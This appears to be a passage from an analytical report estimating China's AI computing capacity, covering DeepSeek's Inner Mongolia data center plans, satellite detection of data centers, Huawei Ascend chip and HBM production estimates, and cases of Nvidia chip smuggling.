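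The other project belongs to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and is at a much earlier stage. According to ifeng's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), Bloomberg reported in July that DeepSeek planned to add 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in Ulanqab, building some of it and renting the rest. At least part of it was to be running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. On August 8, China Daily cited sources who said DeepSeek and the local authorities had held talks but made no commitment, and that DeepSeek was renting only a limited amount of equipment there.

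By September 1, DeepSeek had just raised 50 billion yuan and was putting the money into a gigawatt-scale project in a small Inner Mongolian city, according to People's Daily Online's *AIの未来を照らす中国西部の風力・太陽エネルギー* (2026). Six days later, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) described a site already under construction.

ifeng and TechNode were both repeating Bloomberg's reporting, so they add little evidence of their own. DeepSeek's job advertisements are more independent evidence. In April the company began recruiting people in Ulanqab to deliver and operate data centers, according to Huxiu, and a later advertisement mentioned building a gigawatt-scale campus. A company with no plans in the city would be unlikely to post these advertisements. They are good evidence that DeepSeek intends to build there, but they don't show how much power it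 has secured.

TechNode also reported that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, as fast as Huawei can make them. If each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, like the older Huawei chips at Horinger, they would use about 240 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the planned gigawatt. DeepSeek reportedly wants them to answer users' queries and has no current plans to train models on them. An observer who estimated the size of a training run from the finished campus's power could therefore be badly wrong, even with a perfect count of the chips.

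### From megawatts to chips

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of power, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Other estimates differ mainly because they include different equipment.

| What the estimate covers | Power for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| Chips alone | 70 MW |
| Whole servers, at the load typical of heavy jobs (Parshall) | about 100 MW |
| Scher and Thiergart's figure | about 130 MW |
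| Servers and network switches (Teague and colleagues) | about 150 MW |
| Servers and cooling, at small sites (Parshall) | about 160 MW |

The 150 MW figure comes from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). A 130 MW data center could hold about 80,000 to 130,000 H100s, depending on which of the power figures for whole servers or sites an observer uses.

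The same power also supports more computing each year, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 130 MW building that held 100,000 H100e would hold about 410,000 three years later, if its owner replaced all the chips with the latest ones.

Newer figures are roughly consistent with this. Parshall calculates that one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled designs from late 2024 needs about half as much power per H100e as the H100 itself, which went on sale two years earlier, so efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI's page on Google's Omaha campus gives an estimated 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of IT power in September 2026, or 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. That would be an improvement by a factor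 of about 1.65 a year, though it is a forecast for one campus with a mixture of old and new chips.

The trend describes the best chips on the market, which a rival under export controls may be unable to buy. Horinger, with about 480 H100e per megawatt in 2026, gets less computing from its power than a building full of H100s would. Applying the 1.6 figure to China without checking which chips it can get would overestimate its capacity, by more each year.

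### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They base this on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100e, though at 1.3 kilowatts per chip it would be nearer 8,000.

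The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on a single analysis, but give a physical reason to expect a limit of about this size. Cooling towers and the largest chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers looks out of place on a building that small.

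Parshall also writes that satellites can readily detect sites above about 10 megawatts, but cites *How to Catch a GPU* for this. Both statements depend on Clymer's sample, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Finding data centers across a whole country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. Suppose a province has 100,000 large buildings, of which 20 are data centers, and a classifier recognizes all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one in fifty flagged buildings would be a data center. Analysts would have to check every flagged building against other evidence. A steady electrical load would help, but it isn't unique to AI. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using up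 to 500 megawatts.

A cluster just below the limit could still do useful work. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would complete a training run of about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, three times the size Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024. But the cluster would be tiny by the standards of late 2026, when the largest data center has more than a million H100 equivalents.

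### Could a large cluster stay hidden?

Another approach is to estimate how many chips cannot be traced to an owner. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and can trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China but to no particular company, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, and treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

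A limit of a million chips excludes very little, since a hidden cluster a tenth that size would still matter a great deal. A secret program could also exceed this limit, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and a government could hide a project inside a company whose purchases are publicly known. The count is most useful for checking claims of an enormous secret program, which would need more chips than anyone could plausibly have lost track of.

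The strongest reason to expect a big cluster to be discovered is that building one takes so many people and firms. About 3,000 workers were at the Abilene site in July 2025. Epoch AI points out that such projects involve many separate organizations and that vetting everyone is difficult. It concludes that an AI project of this size would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. Large clusters also need constant repairs, so technicians and spare parts would have to keep arriving long after construction ended. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Teague and colleagues.

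The industries that use enough electricity to mask a large cluster are also few and well documented. Parshall calculates that a site with 20,000 H100s would draw 32 megawatts on average. In the United States, only about fifty industrial sites use enough power for an extra 32 megawatts to be a modest share of their total. All are in industries such as oil refining, steel and chip manufacturing, which publish a lot of data. China makes more than half of the world's steel and aluminum, so the list there would be much longer, and foreigners would have less data to check it against.

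Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100e on the seabed and concluded that satellites would probably reveal the construction work or the repair ships. They think underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings are more likely hiding places. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. These are judgments, because no public study has tested whether outsiders can detect a large AI data center that a government is trying to hide.

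A developer could also use distributed training to spread one run over many small, inconspicuous sites. Normally the chips exchange corrections after every training step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for many steps before sharing a compressed update. In *Import AI 398*, Clark described a Google DeepMind method that cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with almost no loss of quality, in real tests on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

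It is uncertain how much harder large training runs will become to detect. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that training spread across many sites could escape satellite and power monitoring, but that its costs rise steeply towards the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Epoch AI expects most training to stay in single data centers in the near term, because these are growing fast enough to meet demand. Epoch's forecast seems the better guide for two rivals that have no training limits to evade.

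### When finding nothing is evidence

Finding no hidden cluster is evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found one. Parshall works this out for inspectors who visit possible sites at random. If there are $N$ possible sites, $k$ of them are hiding something, and the inspectors make $n$ visits, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

$$P(\text{at least one found}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{d\,n}{N}\right)^{k}$$

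where $d$ is the chance that a visit to a guilty site exposes it.

Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States use enough electricity to hide a cluster of 16 H100s, and that a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would need about 130 such clusters running for two years. If inspectors recognize every cluster they visit, about 5,300 visits over those two years give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is fewer than 3,000 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency already makes. If inspectors recognize only half of the clusters they visit, they need about twice as many visits for the same chance.

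Suppose the inspectors make all 5,300 visits and find nothing. The chance of that result is 5% if the network exists and 100% if it doesn't, so it reduces the odds of a network to one-twentieth of what they were. But it is almost no evidence against a single cluster of 16 chips, which the inspectors had a 98% chance of missing. Spreading a project over more sites makes each one harder to notice but gives the inspectors more chances to find one.

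An outside observer can't send inspectors, but can apply the same reasoning to satellite images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey of a region would find a gigawatt campus 95% of the time and a 5 MW site 10% of the time. If the survey finds neither, the odds of a campus fall to one-twentieth of what they were, while the odds of a 5 MW site fall by only a tenth. The observer can estimate these detection rates by giving analysts images of a region where the sites are already known and counting how many they find. This test will overstate the rates if the owners of those sites never tried to hide them.

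How low the odds must be is a political decision. During the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed about how many inspections were needed to settle doubtful cases. According to War on the Rocks, each side's number reflected how much uncertainty its government would accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides left underground tests out of the treaty they signed in 1963.

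A search that finds nothing also rules out less as chips become more efficient. If satellites can reliably find any site above 10 megawatts, a thorough search today could rule out undisguised clusters larger than about 10,000 H100e. If computing per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year and the rival can get the latest chips, the same search in five years would rule out only undisguised clusters larger than about 100,000 H100e.

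## Counting the chips a country makes itself

A search for data centers will always miss some. Analysts can also count AI chips at the factory, because very few factories can make them. China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, makes most of the country's advanced processors. CXMT makes most Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory placed beside an AI chip's processor. Neither company publishes how many AI parts it makes, so analysts estimate the number from factory capacity, company filings and the chips themselves.

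### What a teardown shows

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a *wafer*, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called *dies*. A packaging firm joins one or more processor dies to memory to make the finished chip. In a *teardown*, engineers buy a chip, open the package, photograph the dies and examine thin slices of them under an electron microscope.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei smartphone processor. Its die measured about 140 mm². The closest wires were 32.5 nanometers apart, and the basic blocks of circuitry were 228 nanometers high, 9.5% shorter than in SMIC's previous manufacturing process. Such measurements can identify the factory and the process it used. Markings on the memory can identify its maker and sometimes its age. One memory package came from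 CXMT and carried a date code for week 45 of 2025. But other phones of the same version had Samsung memory, so an analyst with a single sample could easily have misjudged who supplies Huawei's memory.

A teardown also can't show how the parts reached the buyer. Most observers assumed that SMIC made Huawei's older Ascend 910B until the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights found that its technology came from TSMC, SMIC's much more advanced Taiwanese competitor. heise online's *Surprise* listed three possible explanations. Huawei might have stored dies it bought before September 2020, when both companies say their business ended. TSMC might still be making them, perhaps for an intermediary. Or SMIC might have copied TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected. According to TechPowerUp, SemiAnalysis later reported that Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another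 company, Sophgo. That supports the intermediary explanation.

### The foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies of about 665 mm² each. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had received a 910C and completed its initial analyses, but it released the results only to subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights said publicly in October that several samples contained dies made by TSMC and an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

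This changed what a count of Ascend chips meant, because rising sales were evidence of growing Chinese manufacturing capacity only if SMIC had made the dies. Sales of chips made with stockpiled dies just showed how fast Huawei was using up the stockpile.

Estimates of the stockpile vary. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei, enough for 1 million 910Cs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated more than 2.9 million dies and expected Huawei to run out by mid-2026. They also estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung had shipped 7 million of these in the month between the US announcement of export controls on HBM in December 2024 and when they took full effect.

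It is unclear how many Ascend dies SMIC made in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But SemiAnalysis, where they work, had reported earlier that year that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire raised the possibility that SMIC had made few or none of these chips.

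How much the samples prove depends on how many there were and where they came from. If half of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, ten chips picked at random would all have TSMC dies only about once in a thousand tries. But teardown firms take whatever they can get, which may mean early chips from a single batch. So the samples are good evidence about early production but much weaker evidence about what SMIC was making by the end of 2025.

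No physical teardown of Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, appears to be public yet. The closest substitute is a set of software tests in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). The tests had each core of a 950PR, one of the chip's two main versions, read data from many places in memory. Small differences in the delays sorted the cores into two groups, matching the chip's two dies. Such tests can't show who made the dies or what kind of memory is attached. Huawei's software labels the memory as HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM, though a teardown could settle the question.

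### From wafers to chips

Two formulas give upper limits on how many chips a country can make:

$$\text{limit from processors} = \frac{\text{wafers} \times \text{dies per wafer} \times \text{yield}}{\text{dies per chip}}$$

$$\text{limit from memory} = \frac{\text{usable HBM stacks}}{\text{stacks per chip}}$$

Actual output can't exceed the smaller of the two, and packaging failures reduce it further.

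*Yield* is the share of manufactured dies that work. The simplest model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die. If a die has area $A$ and the wafer has $D$ defects per square centimeter, the average die has $AD$ defects, and the chance that it has none is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

If a wafer has 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a 665 mm² die, like those in the 910C, would have a yield of about 26%. The Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, which would have a yield of about 45%. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer.

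| | 910C design | 950 design |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Chips per wafer (two dies each) | about 11 | about 32 |
| H100e per chip | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| H100e per wafer | about 8 | about 16 |

On these assumptions, Huawei gets twice as much computing power from each wafer by making a weaker chip. McGuire, writing before the 950 went on sale, suggested that its lower performance could mean SMIC was struggling to make powerful AI chips in large numbers. The table supports that reading, but it also shows that a smaller die is a sensible choice for any company using a mediocre process. Epoch AI points out that Huawei also gave up some raw speed by using part of the die to make the 950 easier to program.

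SMIC's real defect density is secret. In an Epoch AI example, a 137 mm² phone chip has a 70% yield, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that density, the yields in the table would fall to 18% and 35%. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

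TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted in March that SMIC's newest process, N+3, would not be viable for AI chips because AI chips are much larger than phone chips. Epoch AI believes that Huawei makes the 950 on N+3, and that the 950PR was already in mass production by March. Low yields make each chip expensive, but a customer with no better supplier may pay anyway.

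The simple model is also too strict, because a die with a defect may still be usable. Shan and Patel found many versions of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. They explain that Huawei grades imperfect dies and memory stacks and pairs the weaker dies with the weaker stacks. Huawei can therefore sell more chips than the model predicts, but an observer who assumes that they all meet the top specification will overestimate their computing power.

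For 2026, none of this changes the total much, because Huawei has a much harder time getting memory than dies. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that SMIC's advanced production lines would reach 60,000 wafers a month. At 32 chips per wafer, a million Ascend 950s would need about 31,000 wafers, or about two weeks of output. Even if the yield were a third of what the table assumes, SMIC could make the dies in less than two months.

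### Why memory is scarce

An HBM stack consists of eight or more memory dies bonded on top of one another and connected to the processor by thousands of tiny wires. Much of an AI processor sits idle unless memory supplies data fast enough.

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, but it has only just started to make HBM. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimated that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expected that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. They checked the low starting figure against CXMT's filings for its stock market listing, which show that ordinary memory brought in about 99% of its revenue in 2025. The filings are unusually good evidence about a secretive industry because CXMT wrote them for investors and regulators.

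Most of the HBM that CXMT makes is unusable. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the memory dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, an overall yield of about 25%. Ordinary memory also gives more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and currently earns higher margins, so CXMT has good commercial reasons to make little HBM. Its future HBM output depends partly on how hard the Chinese government pushes it to make more.

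Accounting for timing cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four, compared with multiplying the forecast of 30,000 wafers a month by twelve. CXMT is expected to reach that rate only at the end of the year, and Epoch AI allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished chip.

Smuggling adds an unknown amount of HBM to China's supply. US rules ban exports of separate HBM stacks to China, but whether they restrict a packaged chip depends on its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information about a smuggler who designs processors too weak for data centers. Packaging firms elsewhere in Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them and ship them to Hong Kong. Couriers carry the packages into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and lift off the memory. Many stacks crack or warp in the process.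 A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one HBM3E unit, a recent type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The price suggests memory is very scarce, but the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no estimate of how much gets through.

### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Because memory limits production, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support.

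| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

Huawei's total comes to 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, or 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is only 6%.

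Some of the four numbers are more reliable than others. To estimate the stockpile, Epoch AI starts with 13 million foreign HBM stacks and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. The chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including packaging losses. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 of the 910C chips after further losses. Using smuggled memory in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. The subtraction magnifies errors. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the estimate of 280,000 chips would fall to 150,000.

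Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It treated any unusual increase in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in smuggling as sales of smuggled HBM, then converted that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte. If the $4,000 unit in Shenzhen held 24 gigabytes, the buyer paid about $167 per gigabyte. Much of that probably went to middlemen. But if the distributors also charged more than $15, the same revenue represents less memory, and the estimate of 80,000 chips is too high. Any HBM smuggled through other channels would make the true figure higher.

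The 750,000 comes from a report of Huawei's planned shipments. Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from Huawei's reported plans.

### Why the forecasts disagree

Forecasts for 2025 differed by a factor of four. McGuire reports that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 from Huawei alone. The research firm IDC later put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. The highest forecast was therefore the closest to Huawei's reported shipments. The Commerce Department's figure might still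 be reasonable if the department meant to count only chips with Chinese-made dies.

Patel and colleagues were less accurate about 2026. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and thought Huawei's production would fall without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is close to theirs, though it implies about a third less memory because Epoch AI assumes 96 gigabytes for each 950DT and 128 for a 910C. Of the other chips in Epoch AI's total, 510,000 use foreign memory and 750,000 are 950PRs. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of the work that needs fast memory least, which is processing a user's prompt before the model starts to write its answer. An estimate based on the supply of one scarce part can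 therefore be too low if designers find a way to use less of it.

Some forecasts differ because they count different things. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips for cloud data centers in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. That would be 136% more than in 2025, which implies about 900,000 chips that year. IDC's 2025 total for Chinese companies was 1.65 million, probably because it includes weaker chips that DIGITIMES leaves out. Comparing IDC's 2025 figure with DIGITIMES's 2026 figure would make China's growth look much slower than either firm thinks it is.

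Huawei's Chinese competitors are smaller but growing. According to IDC, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped about 265,000 chips in 2025, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two most advanced models. Adding that target to Huawei's could count the same supplies twice, because both companies depend on SMIC for wafers and compete for the same scarce HBM. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as competitors take a larger share.

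Reports from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the shortage has continued. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Huawei also announced that it would launch the next model, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is three quarters earlier than planned, but observers can infer little about volume from a launch date, and Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that Huawei admitted it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If that becomes common, observers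 will also have to track what Huawei's customers buy.

More Chinese HBM won't close the gap with Nvidia soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese makers, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Without smuggling, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would shrink from a factor of 73 to 11 by 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 to 9. Memory is the best thing to watch in 2026, but by 2028 an observer may learn more from the quality of SMIC's processors.

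### What H100 equivalents leave out

The H100e compares chips by their peak speeds, which they rarely reach in practice. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although its peak speed is 76% of the H100's. At 60%, the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would be worth about 260,000 H100s, instead of about 330,000.

Software explains part of the difference. It divides the work among the chips and keeps them supplied with data. In one SemiAnalysis test, a single rack of Nvidia chips produced nearly five times as much text with one program as with another. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software, CANN, years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

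Networking matters most for training. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and plans to link 8,192 in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. It advertises a connection speed for each chip, but Epoch AI explains that this is only the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Congestion may delay data headed for a distant chip. Huawei hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to estimate how much this slows training.

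The unit can also make Huawei look weaker than it is. When a model writes an answer, memory speed often matters more than calculating speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output has almost 200 times the total calculating speed of Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM, but only 71 times the memory speed.

The software penalty may be shrinking too. On September 30, DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Ascend chips. Shan and Patel, who examined the tools, describe Huawei's software as mature, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that it is years behind. DeepSeek's 60% figure is for an older chip, so an observer who applied it to the 950 could underestimate the performance Huawei's customers get.

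## Counting imported and smuggled chips

Chinese AI companies also use large numbers of foreign chips, most of them designed by Nvidia. They bought some legally, and those sales appear in Nvidia's accounts. Smugglers brought in others, and analysts have to estimate their number from criminal cases and China's black market. The estimates cover finished chips, so they leave out the smuggled memory that Huawei attaches to its own processors.

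### Legal sales

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker chips to fit within the limits, and the H20 was the most important of them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between 2024 and April 2025, when Washington began to require a license for them. Epoch AI converts this to about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That figure is consistent with 1.5 million H20s at roughly $12,000 each, each with about 15% of an H100's peak speed. The H20 also has more and faster memory than the H100, so H100e understates its value for answering users' questions. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then limited imports.

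The next chip on offer was the H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100 and so counts as one H100e. In January 2026 the US government began to consider H200 export applications case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In July the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

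Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She didn't explain why. AsiaOne also published two figures that are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, both from Reuters' unnamed sources.

| What the figure covers | Number of H200s |
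|---|---|
| US licenses, if all ten companies have the same allowance | up to 1,000,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval | about 600,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to October 25, at an assumed $30,000 each | about 80,000 |
| Obtained by each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 |

The $2.4 billion can't have paid for all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, because that would be only $4,000 per chip. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in another period or place, or the 600,000 figure is wrong. The stock is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's remark that there were few H200 orders, unless someone shipped the chips before Chinese buyers had committed to them. Revenue is the most reliable of these numbers, since Nvidia must answer to investors for it, but it doesn't show whether the chips have entered mainland China. If Beijing let in 600,000 H200s, China would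 gain about two-thirds as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 output.

### Chips missing from the supply chain

A smuggler has to obtain a chip outside China and then get it to a buyer inside, so Epoch AI estimates the total number of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence about each stage. *Diversion* evidence, such as indictments and missing stock, covers chips leaving legal sales channels. *Resale* evidence covers the sellers in China and the size of their deals. Nearly every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

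For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the total, and their H100e figures depend on a guess about which chips were involved. Epoch AI assumes that half of the Supermicro chips and 80% of the Megaspeed chips were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e. If Megaspeed's missing chips were all H100s, they would come to 50,000 H100e instead of 111,000.

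The strongest evidence covers very few chips. A plea deal in one of the smaller cases, against a company called Hao Global, supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China, which is less than 1% of the alleged total.

Supermicro, an American company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and that most of these went on to China through brokers. They argue, among other things, that the buyer had nowhere to store or use so much equipment. The only specific amount they say reached China is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. At the average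 value for the whole case, that would be about 29,000 H100e. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the case does not name Supermicro itself (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China, which is a reasonable reading of the allegations, though no court has yet accepted them.

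The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a gap between the number of chips it imported and the number found at its sites. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some of those may have been in transit, in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, and the two counts may not refer to the same date. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China.

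Megaspeed denies any smuggling and says US officials, the Malaysian government and Nvidia all inspected it over six months and found no violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the smuggling claims "debunked". But Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the US Justice Department has since taken over a criminal investigation of the company. Inspecting known sites would also reveal little about chips that had already left them.

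### The detection rate

To get from alleged cases to a total, an analyst has to remove allegations that are false and then allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

$$\text{chips smuggled} = \frac{\text{chips alleged} \times \text{share that really reached China}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

The *detection rate* is the share of all diverted chips that has come to light. The estimated total of diverted chips depends heavily on this rate, as the table shows for 282,000 alleged H100e before any correction for false allegations.

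| Detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 H100e |
| 60% | 470,000 H100e |
| 25% | 1.1 million H100e |
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e |

Epoch AI is inconsistent about the range it used. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%. The median is about 25% in both places, so the central estimate would hardly change. The bottom of the range changes more, with an implied total of 350,000 in one case and 470,000 in the other.

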